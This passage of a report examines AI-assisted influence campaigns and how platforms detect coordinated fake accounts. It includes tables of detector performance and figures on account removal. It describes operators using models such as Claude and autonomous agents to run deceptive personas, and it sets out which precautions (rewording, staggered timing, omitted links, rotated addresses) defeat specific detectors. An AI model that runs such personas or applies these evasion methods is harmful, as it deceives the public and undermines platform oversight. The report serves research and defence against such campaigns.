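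The Iranian campaign was much smaller but better at attracting followers. Meta removed 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that originated in Iran and targeted Americans. Its description matches the newspaper's so closely that the two networks are almost certainly the same. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They ran meme accounts critical of Republicans, posted about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and tagged real journalists and politicians. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

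Meta attributes less of the Iranian network's activity to AI than The New York Times did. It says the operators used AI to make some of the content, but its section on the network doesn't mention agents or say that software opened the accounts. US intelligence agencies may have information that Meta lacks, or Meta may have left it out. Until Meta or the agencies publish the evidence, the claim that agents opened the accounts rests on what officials and researchers told reporters.

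The Iranian network is also an odd example of automation at scale because it had only 35 accounts. Baskayev, the former troll, kept 20 accounts on a single Russian forum, so two people could have managed 35 without any agents. The network's Instagram accounts gained an average of more than 2,000 followers each by posting memes that people liked, which is an old method. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) calls the tactics not especially novel. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the engagement was "meaningful but limited" and that none of the operators' messages to politicians and news outlets had led to a collaboration.

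According to The Express Tribune, the New York Times investigation presented all these campaigns as relatively crude. They mattered because they showed that freely available models could automate work that used to need many people. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the newspaper that campaigns led by agents would probably become more common because agents can operate at scale and pass for human users.

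### More AI has not meant more followers

Meta identified generative AI use in every coordinated network in its August report, even if only for profile photos. A year earlier, it had regarded AI-made content as an occasional tactic. The networks differ enough to compare how their operators used AI and how many accounts followed them.

| Run from | Main audience | Accounts removed | Accounts following | What AI did |
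|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, for clients | France, Britain, Australia, several others | 1,259 | 248,000 on Instagram, 32,500 on Facebook Pages | Wrote comments automatically |
| Iran | United States | 35 | 79,400 on Instagram | Made some of the posts |
| Iran | Azerbaijan | 111 | 77,200 on Instagram, 23,600 on Pages | Made images and videos with invented characters |
| Russia | Armenia and Armenians abroad | 38 | 10,400 on Instagram, 9,600 on Pages | Made videos that matched the personas' photos |
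| Ukraine and Bulgaria | Europe and the United States | 88 | 500 on Instagram | Wrote articles for fake news sites |
| Russia | France and other Western countries | 15 | 200 on Instagram, 200 on Pages | Made personas' photos, videos and biographies, and research articles |

The Russian network in the last row had the most elaborate personas. Its operators invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", and made videos in which its fictional staff of analysts and former officials talked to the camera. Meta found the network after a tip from OpenAI. The operators had spent about $6,400 on advertisements, but the network had at most 400 followers. The Iranian meme accounts, which showed far less evidence of AI use, had about 200 times as many followers.

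Six networks are too few to prove anything about cause, and follower counts are a rough guide to reach, but the results fit what Anthropic saw among the operators it caught. Most of the material they produced got little or no genuine engagement, in some cases because Anthropic stepped in before they had built an audience. The widest genuine reach came through state media, whose radio stations and television channels already had audiences. One Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station set up by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. Anthropic put that operation in Category Four, two steps above the networks of fake X accounts, and a social media takedown would not stop the station from broadcasting.

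### The swarm forecast

Some fear that these clumsy networks are an early version of something much more capable. In a *Science* article published eight months before the New York Times investigation, Schroeder, Cha and 20 co-authors, including Menczer, defined a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five features. The documented cases match some of these features better than others.

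| A swarm... | Closest documented case | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| keeps lasting identities and memory | The personas in Anthropic's 2025 case, with stored political leanings | Good for stored opinions, thin for memory of past conversations |
| coordinates towards shared goals while varying tone and content | The agents in the 2026 campaigns, and the Israeli network's automated comments | Fair, though the agents may have followed an operator's plan rather than coordinated among themselves |
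| adapts in real time to engagement, platform cues and people's responses | Claude's choices about what each persona should like or answer | Weak, since choosing a reply is a long way from learning what works |
| needs little human oversight | The agents in the 2026 campaigns | Officials' statements, which Meta's account of the Iranian network does not confirm |
| can operate across platforms | The 2026 campaigns on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok | Good |

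The forecast depends most on the third feature. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to run huge numbers of small experiments, possibly millions, to see which wording gets a response, and then to spread the winning version faster than any human team could. They also expect agents to map social networks, join vulnerable communities and gradually shift opinion there over long periods. A network that could do this would not need viral posts. None of the operators in the cases above did anything close to this, and those who tracked results, such as the Istanbul company with its dashboards, were counting views they had faked.

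The Russian troll factory's 2016 Twitter campaign reached few people and had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to its reliance on people, who are expensive, slow, and unable to test many versions of a message, and they think AI can remove those limits. If they are right, influence should grow as labour gets cheaper. The 2026 networks had cheap labour, but most still reached almost nobody, which suggests that getting an audience was always a separate problem. However, operators who use AI only to produce more of the same posts have not really tested the forecast, which is about agents that learn.

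The article says the harms depend on how platforms rank posts and what they earn from engagement, and it allows that people may move to smaller communities or rely more on news outlets they trust. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether they influence public opinion.

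### Campaigns that nobody caught

The low reach of exposed networks may not be typical, because investigators may be finding the careless ones. Yang and Menczer could search for fox8 only because its operator had failed to filter out the AI's refusals. Articles published three minutes apart gave LKM away. Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor only their own customers, so an operator who runs an open-weight model on private machines never appears in their reports unless somebody else finds the accounts. An analysis of the 2024 US elections in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports on harm involving AI, concludes that AI mainly helped foreign campaigns produce more low-quality content, but acknowledges that researchers may have missed operations good enough to avoid detection.

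Carelessness doesn't explain every exposure, though. Meta found the Iranian operators who targeted Americans even though they routed all their traffic through the United States and Canada, and it found those who targeted Africa even though they used clean devices and proxy addresses. A campaign that reaches many people is also harder to hide than a tiny one because more people can report it, although people who enjoy a meme have little reason to ask who made it.

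Published cases are also biased towards novelty. Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases, which were not typical misuse, and newspapers have similar reasons to prefer stories about agents to stories about copied text. The public record therefore probably exaggerates how much of today's fake activity relies on advanced AI, but it may leave out the operators who use AI best.

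## How are coordinated accounts detected, and which signals survive AI-written posts?

To find fake accounts, investigators can judge a single account by its profile and habits, judge posts by their wording, or look for groups of accounts that behave more alike than unrelated accounts would. AI-written posts have made wording an unreliable signal and have defeated some older ways of finding groups. Other group methods still work because an operator who wants many accounts to push one message has to make them behave alike in some respect.

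### Judging one account

To build a detector that classifies accounts one at a time, researchers collect accounts they believe to be real or fake, measure features of each one, such as follower count and posts per day, and train a program to tell the two groups apart. Botometer, a tool from Indiana University, uses more than 1,000 such features.

When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more real accounts than fake ones. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, 0.1% of them are fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of real users.

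| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 100,000 | 95,000 |
| Real | 99,900,000 | 999,000 |

Of the 1,094,000 flagged accounts, only 8.7% are fake. A platform that banned them all would ban more than ten real users for every fake one. Checking each account by hand for five minutes would take about 91,000 hours, or 45 people working for a year.

Let p be the share of accounts that are fake, c the share of fakes the detector catches, and w the share of real users it wrongly flags. Then

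share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

When fake accounts are a tiny share of all accounts, the share of real users wrongly flagged matters far more than the share of fakes caught. Catching every fake instead of 95% would add only 5,000 correct flags. For 95 flags in 100 to be right, the share of real users wrongly flagged would have to fall from 1% to 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, point out that missing fake accounts lets harm grow, while wrongly flagging real ones erodes users' trust. Platforms therefore have good reason to require high confidence before they remove anyone, and to look for networks, where one investigation can determine whether hundreds of accounts are fake.

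This problem is hard to see in laboratory tests because so many of the accounts are fake. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) mixed 1,907 real Reddit users with 1,000 simulated accounts run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They instructed the simulated accounts to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics in six news forums, while also chatting about other news. To disguise these accounts, the researchers gave them realistic statistics, such as posting frequency and comments written per post.

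Four detectors that used only such profile figures were right about 71–78% of the time. The same four had scored 96–97% on a set of Twitter accounts from 2015. Even 71–78% overstates their ability, since labeling every account human would have been right about 66% of the time.

Botometer also performed poorly on real AI-run accounts. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* reports that Botometer gave accounts in the fox8 network mostly human-like scores. Botometer's developers had trained that version before ChatGPT came out.

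### Judging the posts

Operators of fake accounts used to reveal themselves through their wording. Some wrote awkwardly in a foreign language, and others pasted the same sentence into many accounts. A language model lets them avoid both at almost no cost.

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people recognised AI-written text only 50–52% of the time, barely better than chance, and describes automatic detection as unreliable on short posts. In the BotSim test, a detector that read only the text was right 50.8% of the time. When Qiao and colleagues gave language models the same task, GPT-4 Turbo did best, scoring 71% after seeing five examples, and every other combination of model and examples scored below 60%. GPT-4o-mini is a weak writer by the standards of late 2026, so current models are probably no easier to spot.

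Detectors built to recognise AI text did no better outside the laboratory. Yang and Menczer found that these detectors could not distinguish the fox8 accounts from human ones.

The style of AI-written posts still gives some evidence. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) had an open-weight model imitate 100 real channels on the messaging service Telegram. A simple program using short runs of letters could tell the imitations from the same channels' real posts with a score of 0.96. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen real item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some of that success came from the passage of time rather than from AI, because the program could also tell the channels' older real posts from their newer ones, with a score of 0.66. The program was also trained on posts by the same model that wrote the imitations,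 and a platform facing an unknown operator may not have such posts.

Even reliably recognising AI text would not be enough to identify fake accounts. Many real people use AI to write or translate their posts, and a paid troll can run fake accounts without using AI.

### Finding the group

Group methods start from the assumption that real users act more or less independently. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a procedure that much later work has followed:

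1. **Choose a trace.** A trace is something accounts leave behind that could reveal a common operator, such as the links they share, the posts they repost, the images they use or the minutes in which they post.
2. **Connect accounts to traces.** The result is a network with accounts on one side and, for example, links on the other. Popular items count for less, since nobody should fall under suspicion for mentioning the same celebrity as a million other people.
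3. **Compare accounts.** The program drops the links from the network and connects the accounts directly, with a stronger tie between accounts that have more traces in common.
4. **Keep the improbable similarities.** Weak ties, which chance could explain, go.
5. **Cluster.** Accounts that remain connected form the suspicious groups, which a person should then inspect.

One common way to compare two accounts is to divide the number of items both posted by the number of different items they posted in total. If one account posted six links, another posted five, and four were the same, they posted seven different links, so their similarity is 4/7, or 0.57. Two unrelated accounts that posted the same numbers of links but had only one in common would score 1/10.

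The more pairs of accounts are compared, the more improbable a similarity has to be to suggest coordination. A platform with 100 million accounts has about 5 quadrillion pairs. Suppose that two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 100 chance of posting the same link in the same minute on any given day. The chance that they do so on all of five days is 1 in 10 billion, so about 500,000 pairs would still match by luck. Ten such days would almost never happen by luck to any pair. Real users are not fully independent, though. Two supporters of one football club may share the same links for years, which is why the discount for popular items matters and the surviving clusters need a human check.

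Researchers disagree about when similar behavior counts as coordination. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, lists three approaches: a fixed threshold, a statistical test of each tie between accounts, and a limit on the time between matching actions. It also recommends compound traces, such as the same link posted with the same hashtag, because two things are less likely to match by chance than one. A fixed threshold is simple but arbitrary. For example, one analysis of tweets about Britain's 2019 election counted accounts as coordinated if the similarity score between them was in the top 1%. That rule would find coordinated accounts in any dataset, because some scores are always in the top 1%.

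*Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020), which introduced the tweets used in that analysis, avoided a single cut-off. Its filter removed ties that carried little information and kept groups with different degrees of coordination for closer study. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes combining the two approaches, with researchers first keeping every statistically significant tie and then raising the similarity threshold in steps. A platform that plans to ban users would want a strict threshold, which misses more fakes but wrongly flags fewer real users.

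Coordinated accounts can leave traces outside the text of their posts. Pacheco and colleagues looked at Twitter handles, which users can change at will, and searched for groups that passed the same handles around. The researchers found 7,879 accounts that had shared handles with others. In March 2017, 23 accounts took turns using a single handle within five days, perhaps to keep an old persona alive after people had reported it. Twitter later banned the handle, but 21 of the 23 accounts were still active when the researchers wrote their paper. Another cluster of six accounts used names both for and against Donald Trump and pretended to raise money for each side.

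In BotSim, detectors that used data on who replied to whom did best, with accuracies of 73–90%, but the simulation made their task easier. The real users' comments were recorded from Reddit, so no human ever answered a bot. A detector could therefore learn that accounts with no replies from real users are bots, a rule that helps only where real users don't reply to bots. When Qiao and colleagues reversed some of the connections to imitate humans replying to bots, accuracy at first fell. The Anthropic case of 2025, in which personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, suggests that capable operators already avoid this isolation.

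### What only the platform sees

Outside researchers rely on the public posts that platforms let them access. Platforms also have the internet address and device used for each login, the phone number and email address used for each sign-up, and the times when accounts log in and out. If 300 accounts that claim to be American log in from the same six phones, the shared phones are strong evidence of coordination, however well the posts are written.

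A shared internet address or device doesn't prove that accounts are coordinated. Everyone in a university or an office may appear under one address, and mobile networks often put many customers behind the same one. Several accounts on one phone may belong to a family. These signals are therefore most useful in combination with a public one. An address shared by 300 people is weak evidence of coordination, but the evidence is much stronger if all 300 also repost the same obscure website.

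Operators clearly expect platforms to check how accounts connect. The Istanbul company that used Claude to manage fake X accounts kept renewing the accounts' cookies and internet addresses, and the Iranian operators Meta caught had routed their traffic through North America. Platforms rarely publish how they weigh these signals, because operators could use that information to evade detection, so outsiders can't measure how much the signals contribute to catching fake accounts.

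A tip can help more than a better detector because it raises the base rate, the share of fakes among the accounts being checked. Suppose an AI company reports one customer, and the platform finds 1,000 accounts connected with that customer's website, half of them fake. With the same error rates, the detector from the earlier example would flag 475 fakes and 5 real users, so 99% of its flags would be right instead of 8.7%. Meta's discovery of the fictional "International Burke Institute" began with information from OpenAI. Schroeder and colleagues want civil-society groups, investigative journalists and whistleblowers to supply more such leads, so that investigators can check technical signals against other kinds of evidence.

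### Which signals AI removes

The clearest test of group methods against AI-written campaigns also comes from TeleTwin. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran in 2025. They then added fake channels to the data without posting anything to Telegram. Because they had made the campaigns themselves, they knew exactly which channels were involved, which researchers almost never know about real campaigns.

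Campaigns typically had ten channels, but some had five or twenty. Each channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. In most versions, each channel also published four posts a day pushing an invented claim, such as that a fictitious relief group was diverting aid convoys. The researchers varied whether the channels copied, reworded or translated the claim, whether they posted within five minutes of one another or over six hours, and whether they included a link. They tested five detectors on 20 such combinations, running each combination three times with new text.

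| What the detector compares | Where it worked | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts (perfect) | Rewording (0.36–0.53) |
| Links shared within an hour | Posts with a common link (perfect) | Leaving the link out |
| Posts in the same two minutes | Posting within five minutes (0.95–0.97) | Spreading posts over six hours (0.42–0.54) |
| Overlapping words | Reworded claims with distinctive names (0.86–0.93) | Only five channels (0.63) or vague claims (0.74–0.80) |
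| Similar meaning | All campaigns with four claims a day (1.00) | One vague claim a day (0.87–0.94, with almost no campaign channels near the top) |

Text comparison failed as soon as the operator reworded the posts, link comparison when they left out the link, and timing comparison when they scheduled posts at different times. All three precautions are now easy, but only rewording became easy because of language models. Operators could always leave out links or vary their schedules, but in 2016 they still had to pay people to write the same claim in ten different ways.

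Detection that compares the meaning of posts was much harder to evade. The detector turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a Russian post and its English translation get similar lists. It found campaigns in two languages as easily as campaigns in one, and it still found them during the surge of messages in the war between Israel and Iran.

Detection failed in practice for quiet campaigns, although the score looks respectable. At most one of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign, because ordinary channels that relay the same news agencies resembled one another more than the campaign's channels did.

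The quiet campaigns are still a partial success against firehosing, though, because the technique depends on volume and repetition. A channel that makes its claim once a day instead of four times has cut its output by three quarters. An operator could make up the difference with four times as many channels, but would then have to pay for and maintain them. The detector can't stop the propaganda, but it can find high-volume campaigns more easily than quiet ones.

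The test's results may not carry over to accounts that mostly reply to other people, because Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers. The campaigns also did not react when a detector caught them, whereas a real operator would.

AI-generated profile photos also remove a source of evidence, because investigators can't trace them to an original owner as they could in principle with stolen photos like those the fox8 accounts used.

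Many operators don't take even simple precautions. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) searched X for Chinese-language accounts that repeated other accounts' wording, using posts from May 2024 to March 2026 that X had classified as Japanese. They found 734,173 coordinated accounts with about 495 million posts in total. The most common message appeared 65.6 million times, but only 2,327 of those posts matched it exactly before the researchers removed emoji, links, spaces and invisible characters. These small variations can fool a search for identical text but are easy to undo, unlike a full rewrite by a language model.

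X had suspended 96.8% of these accounts when the researchers checked, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. The researchers treat this as support for their method rather than proof, since X doesn't publish its reasons for suspending accounts and may have used the same clue. Most of the posts were not political. Commercial spammers who expect to lose their accounts may not bother to disguise them, so searching for copied text is still worthwhile even though a careful propagandist would evade it.

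### Which signals persist

Shared infrastructure remains a useful signal because AI-written posts don't hide it. Even if AI gives each account a distinct voice, the accounts still need internet addresses, devices and phone numbers, and an operator can only hide that these are shared by paying for separate ones. Shared hosting, for instance, helped Anthropic link the French agency LKM's invented news sites.

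A common goal is also hard to disguise. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a small social network of 50 AI agents. Ten had orders to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the candidate. The researchers ran three versions of the simulation, three times each. In the first, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to review results and vote on tactics. The researchers never told the agents how to coordinate.

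| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Group votes | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of their posts' meaning | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The agents reposted one another about as much when they only knew who their teammates were as when they held meetings. One agent explained that it was repeating a message similar to one that had already done well, and others reposted things because several teammates had. So an operator may not need to write a script or send orders that an investigator could later find.

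The first column matters just as much for detection. Agents that did not know who their teammates were still posted and reposted far more alike than ordinary agents did, because they were all trying to achieve the same thing. Better coordination brought more attention, with ordinary agents reposting each campaign post 1.19 times on average in the voting version, up from 0.75 when campaign agents knew only the goal. But it also made the campaign agents' reposting more alike, so the tactics that helped the campaign spread would also have made it easier to detect.

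However, the researchers did not ask the agents to avoid detection. An operator could tell them to repost strangers more often and vary their arguments, though this would weaken the message somewhat. The experiment did not measure how much reach a campaign would lose this way, which is the most important question here. The simulation was also tiny, and campaigners made up a fifth of it.

Account histories are the other durable signal. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) measured how much users' habits changed over time, ignoring what the accounts said. They wrote each account's actions as a string of symbols (T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and dots for long pauses) and its kinds of content, such as links or images, as a second string. They cut the strings into segments, for example wherever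 the user had been inactive for an hour, and calculated how much each segment differed from the one before.

Real people's behavior mostly changed moderately. Bots either changed very little, as if running on a schedule, or changed abruptly, perhaps because someone had given them a new purpose. Accounts in the same campaign changed in similar ways. Tracking these changes could help against operators who buy old accounts to look established, since each account keeps its history and a shift to the new owner's habits would show up in it.

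The researchers measured success with F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of fakes the detector catches. A perfect score is 1.

| Detector | fox8, run with ChatGPT | Average of 32 state campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Same reposts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Same posting times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |

On fox8, the only network in the test known to use a language model, comparing reposts and comparing posting times both detected accounts better than tracking behaviour change, while comparing hashtags did far worse. The fox8 accounts wrote original text but reposted the same things at times that revealed their coordination, so varied wording did not prevent detection. Across the 32 state campaigns, which used a wider range of tactics, the repost and timing methods did much worse. Tracking behaviour change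 still did well, although its scores ranged from 0.71 for a campaign linked to Qatar to perfect on two others.

These scores are probably optimistic. The program learned from other members of the same campaign, so the test measures how well it can find the rest of a partly identified network, not whether it could discover a new one. The reported scores also come from the best of several settings, and each test contained equal numbers of fake and real accounts. At the error rates in the fox8 test, a search of the imaginary platform with 100 million users would flag about 94,000 fakes along with roughly 6 million real people. Behaviour change is therefore better suited to following up a lead than to searching a whole platform.

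*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks for African democracies, suggests looking for further signs, such as agents dividing up tasks, switching to a new framing of an issue at the same time, or reorganising after a platform removes some of them. Accounts that change their behaviour straight after a partial takedown may be the ones the platform missed, though nobody seems to have tested this on a real campaign. The paper also recommends separate tests in each language and dialect, with local speakers judging the idiom, because a detector that works in English may fail in other languages.

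### Monitoring for coordination

Schroeder and colleagues propose running group detection continuously. Platforms and regulators could require programs that scan live traffic for statistically unlikely patterns of coordination, with public audits of how well the programs work. Like takedowns, this monitoring would target accounts that are fake or coordinated, regardless of whether their posts are true. The researchers don't think any detector can be foolproof, so they aim to make manipulation more complicated, more expensive and more likely to be discovered. They expect attackers to train swarms to copy the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots movements.

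They also suggest testing detectors on simulated networks of AI agents, since no defender can see inside a real swarm. TeleTwin shows a weakness in that plan. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis put their campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, where AI agents also ran the ordinary channels, every detector failed. The comparison of meaning, which had scored perfectly on the same type of campaign in real data, scored about 0.6. The main reason was that the simulated ordinary channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones did, though the campaign channels also published more cover posts, which diluted the signal. A detector that fails in such a simulation might therefore work well on a real platform. But real platforms may come to look more like the simulation as ordinary people let AI write more of their posts, and detectors could then fail there too.

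Genuine movements are a harder problem than imperfect simulations because their members also coordinate. Supporters of a strike may all post the same slogan within minutes of an announcement, and a charity may send its members a text to copy. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes coordinated behaviour, which anyone with the data can measure, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which under Meta's definition requires fake accounts to be central. Public data can reveal coordination, but establishing who is behind an account requires the platform's own records or a well-informed source.

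Detectors may also wrongly flag some groups more often than others. To catch 80% of the channels in TeleTwin's hardest quiet campaign, the detector that compares meaning would have wrongly flagged 16.6% of ordinary channels, against at most 0.3% for loud campaigns. It would have flagged 27% of channels sympathetic to Iran and its allies, 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The detector that compares overlapping words made different mistakes, flagging 62.5% of Israeli channels during the war. The percentages are rough because there were only eight Israeli channels, but they show how a seemingly neutral detector could lead to one political side being punished for reading the same sources.

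Schroeder and colleagues suggest optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let each user hide them or rank them lower. A mistaken label does less harm than a mistaken ban, so a platform could use a less certain detector for labels and remove only accounts it has confirmed in other ways. The researchers also want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for correcting errors. They acknowledge that swarms could abuse the shields by reporting their opponents as bots.

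Detectors are more likely to flag ordinary accounts by mistake when propaganda succeeds. In one version of the simulated Telegram, ordinary channels followed the campaign's channels, and 10 to 15 of them in each run began to restate its claims in their own posts. Several of those channels then appeared among the detector's false positives because their posts now resembled the campaign's. A platform that relied on similar content alone could therefore ban people the campaign had persuaded along with the operator's accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that telling the two apart will take other evidence, such as each account's history, its changing position in the network, and who influenced whom.

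## What share of fake accounts do platforms remove, and do the networks come back?

Platforms publish the number of fake accounts they remove but not the share, which they could calculate only if they knew how many they missed. A few outsiders have measured the share by buying or creating fake accounts and counting how many survived. They found that platforms removed between 4% and 96% of the accounts, depending mostly on the platform.

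### What the platforms count

Meta (2026) told a committee of British MPs that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, and that its automated systems had found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. TikTok removed about 148 million fake accounts in the same quarter, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026), and 86 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to B360 Nepal. X's figures are less complete. Fortune (2024) reported that X had suspended 464 million spam accounts in the first half of 2024, and X gave MPs a figure of 800 million, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

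None of these numbers is a catch rate, which would be

catch rate = fakes removed / (fakes removed + fakes missed)

Of the fake accounts Facebook found, its software detected 99.9% before users reported them. This figure doesn't measure the share of all fake accounts that Facebook removed, though it is easy to read it that way. A platform that had 1,000 fake accounts, removed 100 and received no user reports could truthfully report 100% while missing the other 900.

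The counts also vary widely between years. Facebook acted against 6.5 billion fake accounts in 2019, 2.62 billion in 2023 and about 3.5 billion in 2025, according to figures compiled by an advertising trade body and reported by PPC Land. A fall could mean that fewer people tried to open fake accounts, that the platform stopped more of them before they finished signing up, or that its detectors got worse, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

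In its report under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) estimated that the fake accounts it missed made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Between those quarters, removals rose about 60%, from 692 million to 1.1 billion, but fake accounts still made up a larger share of users. This suggests that the number of removals depends mostly on how many fake accounts people try to open.

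If Facebook has around 2 billion daily users, 5% is about 100 million fake accounts. Comparing those with the 1.1 billion removed gives a catch rate of about 92%, but that overstates how well removal works. If an operator's script opens 100 accounts and Facebook deletes 99 within minutes, the catch rate is 99%, yet the operator still has the one account they wanted. Meta's estimate also relies on its staff judging which accounts are fake, so a persona good enough to fool them is counted as a real person.

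Dormant accounts aren't counted among daily users. Meta found about 575,000 of them on Facebook, most of them from Pakistan, that had been created in bursts with a script and then left almost unused. It believes the creators were ageing them to supply scammers. Behavioural detectors have nothing to analyse when accounts do nothing, so Meta relied partly on the accounts' names, some of which were unpronounceable strings of Hindi consonants. Influence operators seem to use similar suppliers, since Meta says some profiles in a pro-Russian network run from France and Spain appeared to come from account farms.

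The bulk counts are almost useless for measuring propaganda, because Facebook's count could double or halve without any influence operation losing an account. The six coordinated networks that Meta described to the MPs had about 1,450 Facebook accounts between them, or one for every 760,000 fake accounts in the quarterly total.

Platforms also remove some real accounts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that about 91% of its enforcement on Facebook was correct at the end of June 2026. That figure is an average across all its rules, so the error rate for fake accounts could be much higher or lower.

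### Buying fakes and counting the survivors

The longest-running outside test comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom), a research body in Riga. Its researchers buy likes, comments and followers from commercial sellers, note which accounts deliver them, and check later which of those accounts still exist. They know the accounts are for hire because they placed the orders.

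For the sixth round, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) opened 28 accounts on seven platforms between September and November 2025 and published 126 non-political posts. Ten sellers supplied roughly 100,000 likes, comments, shares and views, which the researchers traced to 30,011 accounts. They counted the remaining engagement after four weeks and the remaining accounts after five. They also checked the prices of new accounts in three online markets.

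| Platform | Accounts gone after 5 weeks | Engagement gone after 4 weeks | Price of a new account, in euro cents | Implied average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russian) | 96% | 30% | 71.5 | 11 days |
| X | 82% | 57% | 1.3 | 20 days |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% | 6.7 | 44 days |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% | 11.6 | 44 days |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% | 8.6 | 71 days |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% | 0.8 | 141 days |
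| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% | 7.2 | Over 2 years |

StratCom gives two figures for TikTok's engagement, one in its text and another in its table of results.

Platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, up from 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024. This is a plain average of the seven platforms' percentages, so it doesn't mean that platforms removed half of the 30,011 accounts. Excluding VKontakte lowers the average to 43%, still about three times the 2024 figure.

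Platforms that delete fake accounts don't always remove the fake engagement those accounts delivered. VKontakte deleted nearly every fake account but left 70% of the engagement, and Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but left all of it. Posts on either service would still have looked popular after most of the fake accounts were gone. TikTok removed some of the engagement but left nearly all the accounts, which could then be used for new orders.

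The last column is calculated from StratCom's removal rates, assuming that every account has the same risk of removal each day. The average life of an account is then 35 days divided by −ln(share still live). For X, that is 35/1.71, or about 20 days. Dividing the price of an account by its average life gives the daily cost of replacing lost accounts, which is S/T in the earlier cost formula. This cost is less than 0.3 euro cents per live account on every platform except VKontakte, where it is about 6.6 cents.

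In the earlier worked example, running an account with an unsupervised language model cost 2 US cents a day. Replacing the bare accounts that X removes adds only about 0.06 euro cents per account per day, even though X catches four in five within five weeks. If X removed them twice as fast, the operator would still pay very little for replacements. An established account, at the $157 median price that Beluri and colleagues found, would cost nearly $8 a day if it lasted 20 days.

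The calculation is rough because the accounts may have existed for months before StratCom's order, and platforms probably remove some kinds quickly and others never. Still, the 10-day account life assumed in the earlier example seems too short, because only VKontakte came close to it.

The test also covers only accounts that had already got through sign-up. When the researchers tried to create accounts automatically, Facebook and Bluesky suspended them at once, while their software succeeded on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X. Facebook may block most fakes at sign-up but be slow to remove the rest, which would reconcile its enormous counts with a removal rate of 39%.

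TikTok removed the fake activity on posts that the researchers reported, but similar activity stayed up on posts they hadn't reported. The researchers conclude that TikTok's routine detection doesn't yet match what it can do when someone reports a problem.

### Accounts that used AI

StratCom's removal rates cover all kinds of bots, so they can't show whether using a language model helps an account last longer. Two university teams ran AI accounts themselves.

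Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024) at the University of Notre Dame compared the bot policies of LinkedIn, Mastodon, Reddit, TikTok, X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads in *Social Media Bot Policies*, then tried to violate them. Using browser automation software and OpenAI's GPT-4o and DALL-E 3, they managed to open an account and publish a harmless test post on all eight platforms. Meta's platforms were the hardest, and suspended three of the team's accounts before a fourth attempt worked. CAPTCHAs slowed the team down on TikTok, while Reddit, Mastodon and X presented no obstacle. All the successful accounts were still live when the team published its results.

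Meta could count that episode as three fakes caught out of four. The experiment shows that a determined person could get an AI account onto any of these platforms in 2024. It doesn't show how long a working propaganda account would survive, because a bot that posts one harmless message does none of the things that detectors look for.

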